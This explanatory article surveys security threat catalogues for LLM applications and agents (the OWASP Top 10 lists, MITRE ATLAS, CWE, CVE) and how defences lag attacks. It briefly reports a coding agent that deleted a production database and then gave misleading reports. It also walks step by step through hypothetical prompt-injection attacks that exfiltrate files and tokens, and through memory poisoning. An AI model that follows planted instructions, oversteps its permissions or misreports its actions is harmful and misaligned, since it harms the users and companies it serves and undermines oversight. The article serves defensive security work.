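# Security Threat Catalogues for LLM Applications and Agents: What They Cover and Why Defences Lag

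## What is a threat catalogue, and what can be attacked in an LLM application?

A threat catalogue is a published, maintained list of attacks, weaknesses or risks. Each entry has a name, a description and usually some mitigations. Security engineers have kept such lists for ordinary software for decades. In recent years, several organisations have created catalogues for products built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in text and continue it. The best known are two Top 10 lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and ATLAS, a knowledge base from the American research organisation MITRE. Developers use a catalogue to find out what could go wrong with a product before someone attacks it. Security teams also need shared names for attacks, so that a tester and a supplier know whether they are discussing the same one.

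Many of the entries concern LLM applications, which are software with an LLM as one component, such as a support chatbot or an assistant that searches documents. Others concern agents, which are LLM applications that choose and carry out actions over several steps.

### From a model to an agent

Suppose a company gives its staff an e-mail assistant that reads incoming messages, searches the company's files and can send mail. The assistant is built around a model, which only takes a stretch of text, called the context, and produces a continuation. The rest is ordinary software that assembles the context, passes it to the model and uses the output.

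The context opens with the system prompt, where the developer gives standing instructions such as whom the assistant serves and what it should refuse. The employee's request follows. The software often then adds documents it has looked up for that request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) treats the system prompt, the retrieved text and the model's output as points of attack. It includes the output because an application may paste the model's answer into a web page or turn it into a command that runs without anyone checking it.

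With those parts alone, the assistant can answer questions about mail. To act, it needs tools, which are functions the model can call. This assistant has one for reading the inbox, one for searching files and one for sending mail. NIST describes the cycle that makes a system an agent. Software prompts the model, uses the output to select and call a function with specified inputs, and puts the result into the next prompt. Developers often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. Some agents also load skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that add a new ability.

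*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into six parts: the model, a planning module, memory, the tool layer, an interface to other agents, and the runtime software that connects them. Memory ranges from the current conversation to stores that persist across sessions, so a message the agent processed in March may still affect its behaviour in June.

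Outsiders can write into more of these parts than a newcomer might expect.

| Part | In the e-mail assistant | Who can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The LLM that the company rents | Whoever can plant material in the training data |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The application's developer |
| User's request | "Summarise this morning's mail" | The employee |
| Retrieved documents | Files and older messages | Anyone who can add or edit a file, including outsiders whose attachments staff have saved |
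| Tools | Read, search and send | The tool's supplier, through its description; anyone whose text the tool returns |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Indirectly, anyone whose text the assistant has processed |
| Other agents | A calendar agent that asks for meeting details | Whoever controls or has misled that agent |

According to Chu, a typical deployment should give the developer's instructions the most authority, followed by those of the operator (here the company), the user, and finally the environment, which includes tool results. Most agents do not enforce that order. Tool results usually enter the context with nothing to mark them as less trustworthy than the system prompt, so the source with the least authority can steer the agent. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion".

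### How a message becomes an action

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and says the problem arises because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as an employee who talks the assistant out of its ban on discussing salaries. An indirect injection comes from a third party, through a web page, file or message that the model reads. NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed by an indirect injection.

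*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in content that applications were likely to retrieve, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. With the Bing Chat sidebar open, even text that the user could not see on a web page could affect the model. They also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that read e-mails, access personal data and send mail, like the one considered here.

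Suppose an attacker emails an employee. The email looks like a supplier's routine question about an invoice, but it also contains a passage, perhaps in white type on a white background, that asks the employee's AI assistant to find the company's confidential price list and email it to an outside address. The employee then asks the assistant for a summary of the morning's email.

1. The reading tool fetches the message, and the software adds its full text to the context, next to the system prompt and the employee's request.
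2. The model produces the next step. If it takes the hidden passage for an instruction, that step is a call to the file search.
3. The software runs the search with the employee's access rights, and the price list enters the context.
4. The model produces a call to the sending tool, with the price list as the content and the attacker's address as the destination.
5. The employee gets a summary, which may mention only the invoice.

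Every tool has worked correctly, and the assistant has opened only files that the employee could open. David C compares this to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The attack can fail, because developers train models to give retrieved text less authority and filters catch some messages. But NIST judged in March 2025 that the available mitigations did not fully protect against every technique.

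Removing the sending tool would block the obvious way to get data out, but others would remain. OWASP's 2023 entry on prompt injection, *LLM01*, describes a model that inserts an image whose web address contains a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the summary to the attacker's server. With the sending tool, an attacker could also leave the price list alone and have the assistant send the same malicious message to everyone in the employee's address book. Greshake and colleagues warned that injections could spread this way, like computer worms.

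### Threat, technique, weakness, vulnerability, incident, control

Writers on security often use these words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about catalogues starts there. The e-mail attack involves all six.

The threat is that an outsider could obtain the company's files through its assistant. The technique is how the outsider would do it, in this case with an indirect prompt injection sent by e-mail. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), explains that ATLAS separates techniques from tactics, which are the attacker's goals. Getting data out of the company would be a tactic, and several techniques could achieve it.

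A weakness is a type of flaw that isn't specific to one product. MITRE's *About CWE*, which introduces the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), defines it as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The weakness behind the e-mail attack is CWE-1427. According to the definition reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a product with this weakness builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives.

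A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product, usually with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability register, includes CVE-2024-3303, a vulnerability in the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). The record gives the exact versions affected. Not all sources distinguish the two terms this clearly, and some of the definitions that CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre in the United States, quotes from NIST's glossary simply call a vulnerability a "weakness".

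An incident is a specific event, such as the attacker obtaining the price list. An incident may have no CVE number, because the CVE Program advises against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the company built its assistant in-house, the theft could therefore never appear in the register.

A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. OWASP recommended in 2023 that an application ask the user for approval before it sends or deletes mail. David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion, which is that while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant handling a stranger's message would then have no access to the file search or the sending tool. The model would be as easy to confuse as before, but the attacker would gain much less by confusing it.

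### Six kinds of catalogue

Catalogues differ mainly in the question they answer. Two of the examples below have not come up yet. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems. TS 104 223 is a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI, and David C aligns his advice with it.

| Kind | Question | Example | Likely entry for the e-mail attack |
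|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked awareness list | Which risks deserve attention first? | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection, in first place |
| Technique knowledge base | How do attackers proceed? | MITRE ATLAS | LLM prompt injection, linked to the attacker's goals |
| Weakness list | What type of flaw makes the attack possible? | CWE | CWE-1427 |
| Vulnerability register | Which product has the flaw, and in which versions? | CVE | A numbered record, if the assistant is a public product |
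| Incident database | What has happened, and to whom? | AI Incident Database | A report of the theft, if it became public |
| Control catalogue | What should the builder do? | ETSI TS 104 223 | Requirements for secure design and monitoring |

The different kinds of catalogue draw on one another. OWASP (2026) maps the risks in its latest LLM list, published on 3 August, to ATLAS, CWE and NIST's work. According to the software vendor Respan, the incidents behind that list came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. But no kind of catalogue can replace another. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the OWASP list clear and practical, but note that it does not aim to classify attackers' tactics and techniques, so readers learn little from it about what an attacker must be able to do.

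A high rank in one catalogue also doesn't imply many entries in another. Prompt injection leads OWASP's 2026 list despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In summer 2026, GCVE showed only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. That number is not a count of attacks, or even of vulnerable applications. The register omits most in-house products, and a flaw counts towards the 19 only if someone has filed it under CWE-1427.

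### Four dates and two lags

How far do defences trail attacks? Any answer depends on which events one dates, and four matter here:

- **First public demonstration:** someone shows openly that the attack works.
- **Catalogue entry:** a named catalogue publishes an entry that describes it.
- **Availability of a fix or control:** builders can obtain a repair or a protective measure.
- **Use in a stated share of deployed systems:** for example, half of all installations have the fix.

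Documentation lag is the time from the first public demonstration to the catalogue entry. Adoption lag is the time from when a fix or control becomes available to when the stated share of systems uses it.

The documentation lag for indirect prompt injection depends heavily on the catalogue. Greshake and colleagues published on the attack in February 2023. The revision history in OWASP (2024) dates the first version of the LLM list to 1 August 2023, a lag of between five and six months. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the weakness entry to 19 November 2024, a lag of about 21 months. The starting point is also debatable. Prompt injection in general already had its name in 2022, and counting from then makes both lags longer.

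The four events need not happen in the order listed. A fix often precedes the catalogue entry for flaws with CVE numbers, because many disclosure policies, as the CVE Program notes, include an embargo, a period in which the supplier develops a fix and nobody publishes the flaw. The GitLab record, numbered for 2024, appeared on 13 February 2025 and already identified the repaired versions. An entry can also precede the fix, because the CVE Program's rules call for a number whether or not a fix exists. Some controls are older than the attack. For example, least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, was standard advice long before developers connected language models to email inboxes.

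Adoption lag also depends on whether "system" means a product or an instance. CERT/CC distinguishes a product, which a supplier releases, from an instance, which is one deployment of it. GitLab had fixed its product by February 2025, but customers running older copies stayed exposed until someone installed the update. Researchers can sometimes read version numbers remotely and work out what share of installations has the fix. They can't do this for a control such as approval before sending, because a version number doesn't show whether a company has switched it on.

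## What do the OWASP lists cover?

OWASP's two main lists are the Top 10 for LLM Applications, now in its 2026 edition, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. Each entry has a code, such as LLM01 or ASI06. ASI stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produces the agentic list. In the LLM list, the number is also the entry's rank, which OWASP bases mainly on a vote among practitioners and partly on recorded incidents.

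### The ten risks for LLM applications

Prompt Injection (LLM01) has led every edition. As Infosecurity Magazine reports OWASP's definition, it covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, whether the input comes from an attacker or a legitimate user. The e-mail with a hidden passage about a price list is a typical case, but a customer who pastes in a letter containing the words "reply only in French" could also cause one by accident. Web developers protect databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, in a parameterised query. According to Respan, OWASP notes in the 2026 entry that language models have no clean equivalent. Its main advice is to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

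Three entries cover information leaks. In Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02), confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel. Besides the chat reply, OWASP now counts tool-call arguments, the model's reasoning traces, logs and response times as channels. For example, an e-mail assistant could refuse to discuss salaries but still copy a salary letter into a log that every engineer can read. OWASP recommends applying the same classification and redaction rules to every channel.

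Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) concerns material that the application gives the model but doesn't show the user, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. An attacker who gets the e-mail assistant to list its tools might learn that the sending tool accepts any outside address. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary from a security company, quotes OWASP's advice to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". A developer who follows this advice keeps passwords out of the prompt and doesn't rely on secret rules for access control.

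Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) arise in retrieval. An application typically converts each passage in its documents into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. If a supplier keeps two client companies' documents in one store and the search ignores who owns them, a question from one company can retrieve the other's contract. Someone who obtains only the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct the text from them, which is called embedding inversion. Neither failure requires an injected instruction, so OWASP lists this entry separately from LLM01. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP advises checking access rights before retrieval.

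Excessive Agency (LLM03) means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. The entry applies whether the model calls the delete function because of an injection, an ambiguous request or a plain error, since the damage is the same. OWASP advises developers to offer fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. Respan adds that ordinary code outside the model should recheck each privileged call, including its arguments, when it executes.

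In Improper Output Handling (LLM10), software passes the model's output to another component without checking it. For example, a web page might display a summary containing a script, which the reader's browser would then run. The 2026 edition also covers terminals, where control codes in the output can change what a developer sees, and programs that automatically load images from addresses in the output. The image trick that OWASP described under prompt injection in 2023 relies on this automatic loading, so one attack can now fall under two entries. OWASP advises treating all model output as untrusted and validating it before a browser, database or interpreter receives it.

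Supply Chain (LLM04) covers what companies take from others, since few train their own models. A developer might download a base model and an adapter, a small file that adjusts the model for a special task, and find that someone had tampered with the adapter before uploading it. The documentation published with a model describes its origin but provides no guarantees. Respan therefore puts more weight on digital signatures and file hashes, which let a developer confirm that a file is the one its publisher released.

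A genuine file can still contain a poisoned model. In Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05), someone manipulates the data that a model learns from or retrieves. The model may then behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and routine tests miss the problem because the testers don't know the phrase. Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for the security firm DeepStrike, recommends verifying where data came from, watching training for anomalies and monitoring the model's behaviour after release, although monitoring will usually catch such a backdoor only after someone has used it.

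Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) is uncontrolled use of computation. An attacker might send requests that make a reasoning model run for minutes at the company's expense. OWASP advises quotas for each source of requests and limits on spending. The entry also covers copying a model by querying it systematically, because the same lack of limits makes that possible.

Misinformation (LLM07) can occur without an attacker. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of a developer's assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability as critical, leading an engineer to spend three hours looking for it. OWASP recommends grounding answers in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. It distinguishes this entry, which covers incorrect output, from LLM10, which covers output that software uses unsafely, even if the output is correct.

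### What changed between editions

The table traces each entry back through the earlier editions, using Respan's comparison. The 2023 column refers to version 1.1, which Ramdan dates to October 2023. The 2025 edition appeared in November 2024.

| 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure |
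| 3. Excessive Agency | 6. Excessive Agency | 8. Excessive Agency |
| 4. Supply Chain | 3. Supply Chain | 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 3. Training Data Poisoning |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 10. Unbounded Consumption | 4. Model Denial of Service |
| 7. Misinformation | 9. Misinformation | 9. Overreliance |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | 7. System Prompt Leakage | No entry |
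| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | No entry |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | 5. Improper Output Handling | 2. Insecure Output Handling |
| Part of Unbounded Consumption | Part of Unbounded Consumption | 10. Model Theft |
| Split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain | Split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain | 7. Insecure Plugin Design |

A code without a year is ambiguous. "LLM06" meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. A company that wrote its test plan against the 2025 list has to translate the codes before it can compare results. Ramdan found that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

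The 2026 edition has no wholly new category. According to Respan, OWASP widened existing entries instead because it reasoned that thin new categories would fragment the list without improving it. Three of these changes matter most to readers who know an older edition.

The Prompt Injection entry now includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video. For example, an employee might photograph a delivery note and ask an assistant to book in the goods, and the photo could contain an instruction in faint lettering to change the bank details too. A filter that inspects only typed text would miss this. The entry also covers injected instructions that persist in an agent's long-term memory or in the documents it searches. If the instructions arrived by e-mail, deleting the e-mail is not enough, because someone also has to find and remove what the agent saved.

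The change from System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure extends the entry from the system prompt to everything the application assembles out of the user's view: developer instructions, retrieved policy documents, tool specifications and workflow rules. According to Invicti, OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and rates its severity anywhere from informational to critical. For example, an attacker gains nothing from a leaked instruction to answer politely, but can gain a good deal from a leaked rule that refunds under €50 need no approval, even though the rule contains no password.

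Unbounded Consumption began in 2023 as Model Denial of Service, an attack meant to make a service unavailable. The 2025 edition added cost as a concern, and the 2026 edition made it the main one. OWASP is concerned that a request can cost the company more than it costs the sender. Suppose an application allows each account 60 requests an hour, and an attacker finds a request that uses 50 cents' worth of computation. One account can then cost the company $30 an hour, or $720 a day, without exceeding the limit or slowing the service for anyone else. Invicti reports that the entry therefore now calls for controls that count tokens (the units of text by which suppliers usually charge), caps on spending, and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent that has run too long.

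These changes make movements in rank hard to interpret, because voters in 2024 and 2026 weren't judging quite the same ten things. Improper Output Handling fell five places while its scope grew, and Unbounded Consumption rose four places under a partly new description. Test results also go out of date as entries widen. An application that passed a test for LLM01 in 2025 may never have been tested with a hostile image.

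### Building around a model that will be fooled

The leaders of the LLM project open the 2026 edition with a piece of general advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes the same approach as placing enforceable controls around what AI systems can access, decide and do. (OWASP has also taken over a draft standard for such controls.)

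A different design could block the price-list attack without relying on the model to recognise it. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application gives the model only the mail-reading tool. The hidden passage still fools the model into calling the file search, but the surrounding code rejects the call because file search isn't part of summarising mail. When the employee later asks the assistant to send the price list to a named supplier, the code makes the search and sending tools available but blocks any recipient address other than the one the employee gave.

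Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's commentary, describes this as a change in the job itself, after two years in which the industry concentrated on improving the model. That slightly overstates the change, which is mostly one of emphasis. In 2023 OWASP was already recommending approval before an application sends or deletes mail, and Mend.io itself says that application security has had the necessary methods for twenty years. Mend.io more usefully points out that a company can't limit the permissions of AI components it doesn't know it has, and that few companies have a reliable inventory. The point holds even though Mend.io sells tools for making one.

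Restrictions on tools do less to protect the content of the model's answers. In the redesigned assistant, the hidden passage could still insert a false claim into the summary that a supplier has changed its bank account. The employee, who is allowed to make payments, could then pay the attacker even though the code had enforced every rule. Preventing this loss requires checking the claim itself, for example by calling the supplier on a known number, which is closer to OWASP's advice on misinformation than to its advice on permissions.

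### The ten risks for agents

OWASP had covered agents under Excessive Agency since 2023. It launched the second list on 9 December 2025 because it felt it had to cover them in more depth, according to the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and a review board that included members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute checked the work. The examples in the table come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead. Some describe real events or demonstrations, and others are invented scenarios.

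| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal | A message turns "summarise this thread" into "send the thread and its attachments outside" |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Asked to "clean old items", an agent takes valid records for old ones and deletes them |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials it should not have | A minor agent receives a coding assistant's access token and makes a private repository public |
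| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a compromised tool, prompt or other agent while running | Crafted metadata makes a GitHub tool return "next steps", which the agent carries out |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page gets the agent Auto-GPT to download and run an attacker's script |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory affects later tasks | Text planted in the memory of Google's Gemini distorts its answers weeks later |
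| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | A fake agent registers with a copied description and receives privileged instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false alarm leads defence agents to shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | An assistant reports that it has verified a payment, and a finance employee approves a fraud |
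| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and carries on | A coding agent from Replit deletes a production database, then gives misleading reports |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that "these are not theoretical risks", and their post names a case for six of the ten entries. For ASI01, it cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. A single crafted e-mail could make the assistant send out company data without the user clicking on anything. Ramdan notes that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The post names no case for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Those four risks may still be real, but the evidence offered for them at launch was thinner. A named case also isn't necessarily a crime with victims. The Auto-GPT example comes from the security firm Positive Security.

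Several of the examples would fit more than one entry. The Auto-GPT attack starts with a web page that changes what the agent is doing, as in ASI01, but OWASP files it under ASI05 because it ends with code running on the machine. In the GitHub example, the agent follows instructions in a tool's output, which also resembles ASI01. OWASP uses Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as its example of tool misuse. The supply chain entry would fit equally well, since an attacker had compromised the assistant itself. The entries overlap because some describe how an attacker gets in, others describe what the agent does next, and ASI08 describes how far the damage spreads, while a single attack can involve all three.

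The controls are easier to tell apart than the attacks. For tools and code, Sotiropoulos recommends narrow permissions, isolated environments and approval of individual actions. Credentials should be valid only for the workflow that needs them. External tools should have signed descriptions and fixed versions, so that a supplier can't quietly change a tool after the company has reviewed it. Applications should validate text before storing it in memory, and agents should sign the messages they exchange. Rate limits and separation between groups of agents slow down a cascade. For rogue agents, Sotiropoulos advises monitoring for unexpected behaviour and treating it like signs of an insider threat.

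Many of these measures follow a principle that OWASP calls "least agency". Aikido, a security vendor, summarises it as giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. This goes further than least privilege, because an agent with access to exactly the right files can still have too much agency if it can make fifty changes before anyone checks them.

OWASP recommends human approval, a standard control, for important actions, but ASI09 covers cases where the agent's explanation persuades people to approve harmful ones. In the payment example, the finance employee's approval is the control, and the attacker gets past it by influencing what the employee reads. Approval is more effective when the screen shows facts that the application has looked up independently of the agent, such as the actual recipient and amount, than when it shows the agent's explanation.

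OWASP had a longer list of agentic threats before the Top 10. It released the first version in February 2025, and version 1.1, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), came out with the Top 10. Tech Jacks Solutions describes a taxonomy of 15 threats, numbered from T1, which starts from a diagram of a typical agent with its models, tools and memory stores. Some of the threats are new with agents, and others are stronger forms of risks that LLM applications already had. The Top 10 builds on this work but uses a different order. T1, Memory Poisoning, corresponds to ASI06, and T2, Tool Misuse, to ASI02. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they synchronised version 1.1 with the Top 10, so the two are meant to be used together. The longer list suits a team reviewing a design part by part, while the Top 10 is for deciding what to look at first.

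A single threat can be hard to trace across these documents. Poisoned memory is T1 in the taxonomy and ASI06 in the agentic Top 10. In the 2026 LLM list, it appears under Prompt Injection because an injected instruction can persist. It also overlaps with Data and Model Poisoning, which now includes any data that a system retrieves or reuses, and, if the memory relies on embeddings, with Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

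### Component or actor?

The 2026 LLM list covers models that work as components inside an application. Once a model can call tools, remember earlier sessions and affect other systems, OWASP treats it as an actor and refers readers to the agentic list. Mend.io turns this distinction into three questions to ask about every AI component a company finds. Can it call tools or other systems? Does it keep information between sessions? What can it write to, and what depends on that?

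Suppose a developer downloads a project from the internet and asks a coding assistant to repair a failing test. One of the project's files contains an instruction for AI assistants to first run a setup script from an outside address. The assistant reads the file and runs the script, which finds the developer's access token for the company's code and sends it to the attacker. Here is one reasonable way to classify what happened.

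| Step | LLM list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| The note in the file changes what the assistant does | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| The assistant can use the command line and the internet freely | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| The software runs the command without checking it | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
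| The script runs with the developer's rights and takes the token | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| The assistant saves the note as a rule for future sessions | LLM01, through memory | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |

This assistant is an actor by all three of Mend.io's questions. Yet the LLM list covers every step, so the boundary doesn't divide the attacks into two groups. Excessive Agency is the clearest example, because it is on the list for components even though a model can hardly have too much agency unless it can act. Invicti notes that this entry and Unbounded Consumption both explicitly refer to the agentic list, and OWASP advises reading both lists for cases near the boundary.

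A small change of settings can turn the assistant from a component into an actor. Many coding assistants have a mode in which they only suggest commands and the developer decides whether to run them. In that mode the model looks much more like a component, and the poisoned note produces a bad suggestion, which the LLM list covers well enough under LLM01 and LLM10. When the developer switches on automatic execution, the same product becomes an actor. A company that classifies its software only once, at purchase, will eventually have some of it misclassified. It makes more sense to classify each deployment and review that classification when the deployment's permissions change.

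The agentic list is still useful because it is more specific where agents differ from chatbots. A reviewer who has only the LLM list might file most of the coding attack under Excessive Agency and recommend fewer permissions. With the agentic list, the same reviewer would also ask whose credentials the assistant uses, what it may save and where its commands run. Each question leads to a different control. The agentic list also covers forged messages between agents and cascading failures, which have no close counterpart in the LLM list.

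The overlap makes counts of incidents and findings unreliable. EchoLeak is Ramdan's main example of LLM01 and OWASP's example of ASI01, so adding up incidents from both lists would count it twice. Similarly, one tester could report the coding attack as one finding and another could report it as five.

### The lists for MCP and for skills

The note in the coding example came in an ordinary project file. It could also have come in the description of a tool the assistant reached through MCP, or in a skill the developer had installed. The agentic Top 10 covers both routes under ASI04, and OWASP also has narrower lists for MCP and for agent skills. Cycode advises teams whose agents connect to tools over MCP to read the MCP list alongside the agentic one. According to Ramdan, the familiar risk of excessive agency typically appears in MCP as connections with overly broad access rights and tools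 that can change data without confirmation. Skills need separate attention because a reviewer who checks only a skill's code will miss the instructions that come with it.

The MCP and skills lists do not yet have the standing of OWASP's two main lists. An appendix to the 2026 LLM edition maps that edition's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the agentic Top 10 but, according to Invicti, not the MCP or skills lists. OWASP's September 2026 announcement of its new resources does not mention those two lists either.

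## What do MITRE ATLAS and the other catalogues add?

The OWASP lists help developers decide what to design against, but they show little of the order in which an attacker works, which is the main subject of ATLAS. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks, and takes the entries from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training provider CyberDefenders, MITRE and Microsoft began the work in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and it became ATLAS in 2021.

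### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS is a grid in which each column is a tactic, with the techniques for achieving it listed underneath. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, contains 16 tactics. ATT&CK has counterparts for 14 of them, such as Initial Access, Discovery and Exfiltration (getting data out), because an intruder looking for a company's AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to ATLAS. AI Model Access covers the level of access an attacker can get to a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its internals in full. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

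Microsoft's red team, whose staff play the attacker, did both in a 2020 exercise against an internal model that automatically granted cloud resources. According to CyberDefenders, the team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched for inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused.

Many ATLAS techniques have sub-techniques. AI Supply Chain Compromise has six, for hardware, software, data, models, container registries (stores of packaged software) and agent tools. MITRE also labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. For example, it assigns Evade AI Model to predictive systems such as malware detectors, so a company that runs only a chatbot can skip that technique.

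ATLAS links techniques to mitigations, but the mitigations are general. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) calls them "technology agnostic abstractions" and maps each one to controls that an assessor can inspect. A technique can also lack a mitigation. For example, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS data links no mitigation to Tool Definitions, the technique of finding out which tools an agent has.

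Finally, the case studies show how techniques combine in one attack. They include exercises as well as real attacks, although CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems. In one exercise from June 2025, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, showed that prompt injections could extract an organisation's data through an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. ATLAS also covers some attacks that use an AI service without targeting it. According to Zenity, the operators of the SesameOp backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API as a communication channel to send it commands.

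### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

In September 2025 MITRE began labelling each technique with a maturity level, based on the evidence that the technique works. The definitions below come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the examples come from the July 2026 data file.

| Level | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Tampering with the hardware supply chain |
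| Demonstrated | It was effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Altering the prompt template that comes with a model file |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real-world incident targeting an AI-enabled system | Supplying a poisoned agent tool |

The example in the last row is based on an MCP server that secretly copied its users' private data. One such incident is enough for a technique to receive the highest level, so the label doesn't measure how often attackers use it or how often they succeed.

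The maturity rating doesn't measure danger or difficulty either. MITRE rates Consumer Hardware, in which an attacker buys a computer, as realized. It rates Discover AI Model Family as only feasible, although this can be as simple as reading in a product's documentation which model the product uses. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter for sorting ATLAS by maturity, but this sorts techniques by what has been documented about their use. That still helps a security team justify its budget, because "someone has already done this to a company" is a stronger argument than "this worked in a laboratory".

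A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different levels. AI Supply Chain Compromise is rated "realized", but its hardware sub-technique is rated only "feasible". A report that cites just the parent technique can make an attack on AI chips look better documented than it is.

### The techniques for agents

Until autumn 2025, ATLAS described attacks on models in much more detail than attacks on agents. MITRE then worked with Zenity to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques adapted from Zenity's open-source matrix. Most concern an agent's context, configuration or tools.

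AI Agent Context Poisoning means manipulating what the model reads so that the agent's behaviour changes persistently. MITRE distinguishes between instructions planted in a thread, which affect the rest of that conversation and may do so over several sessions, and instructions planted in memory, which also affect later conversations. Starting a new chat gets rid of an instruction planted in the old thread, but not a false note about a supplier's bank account that the e-mail assistant has saved to memory.

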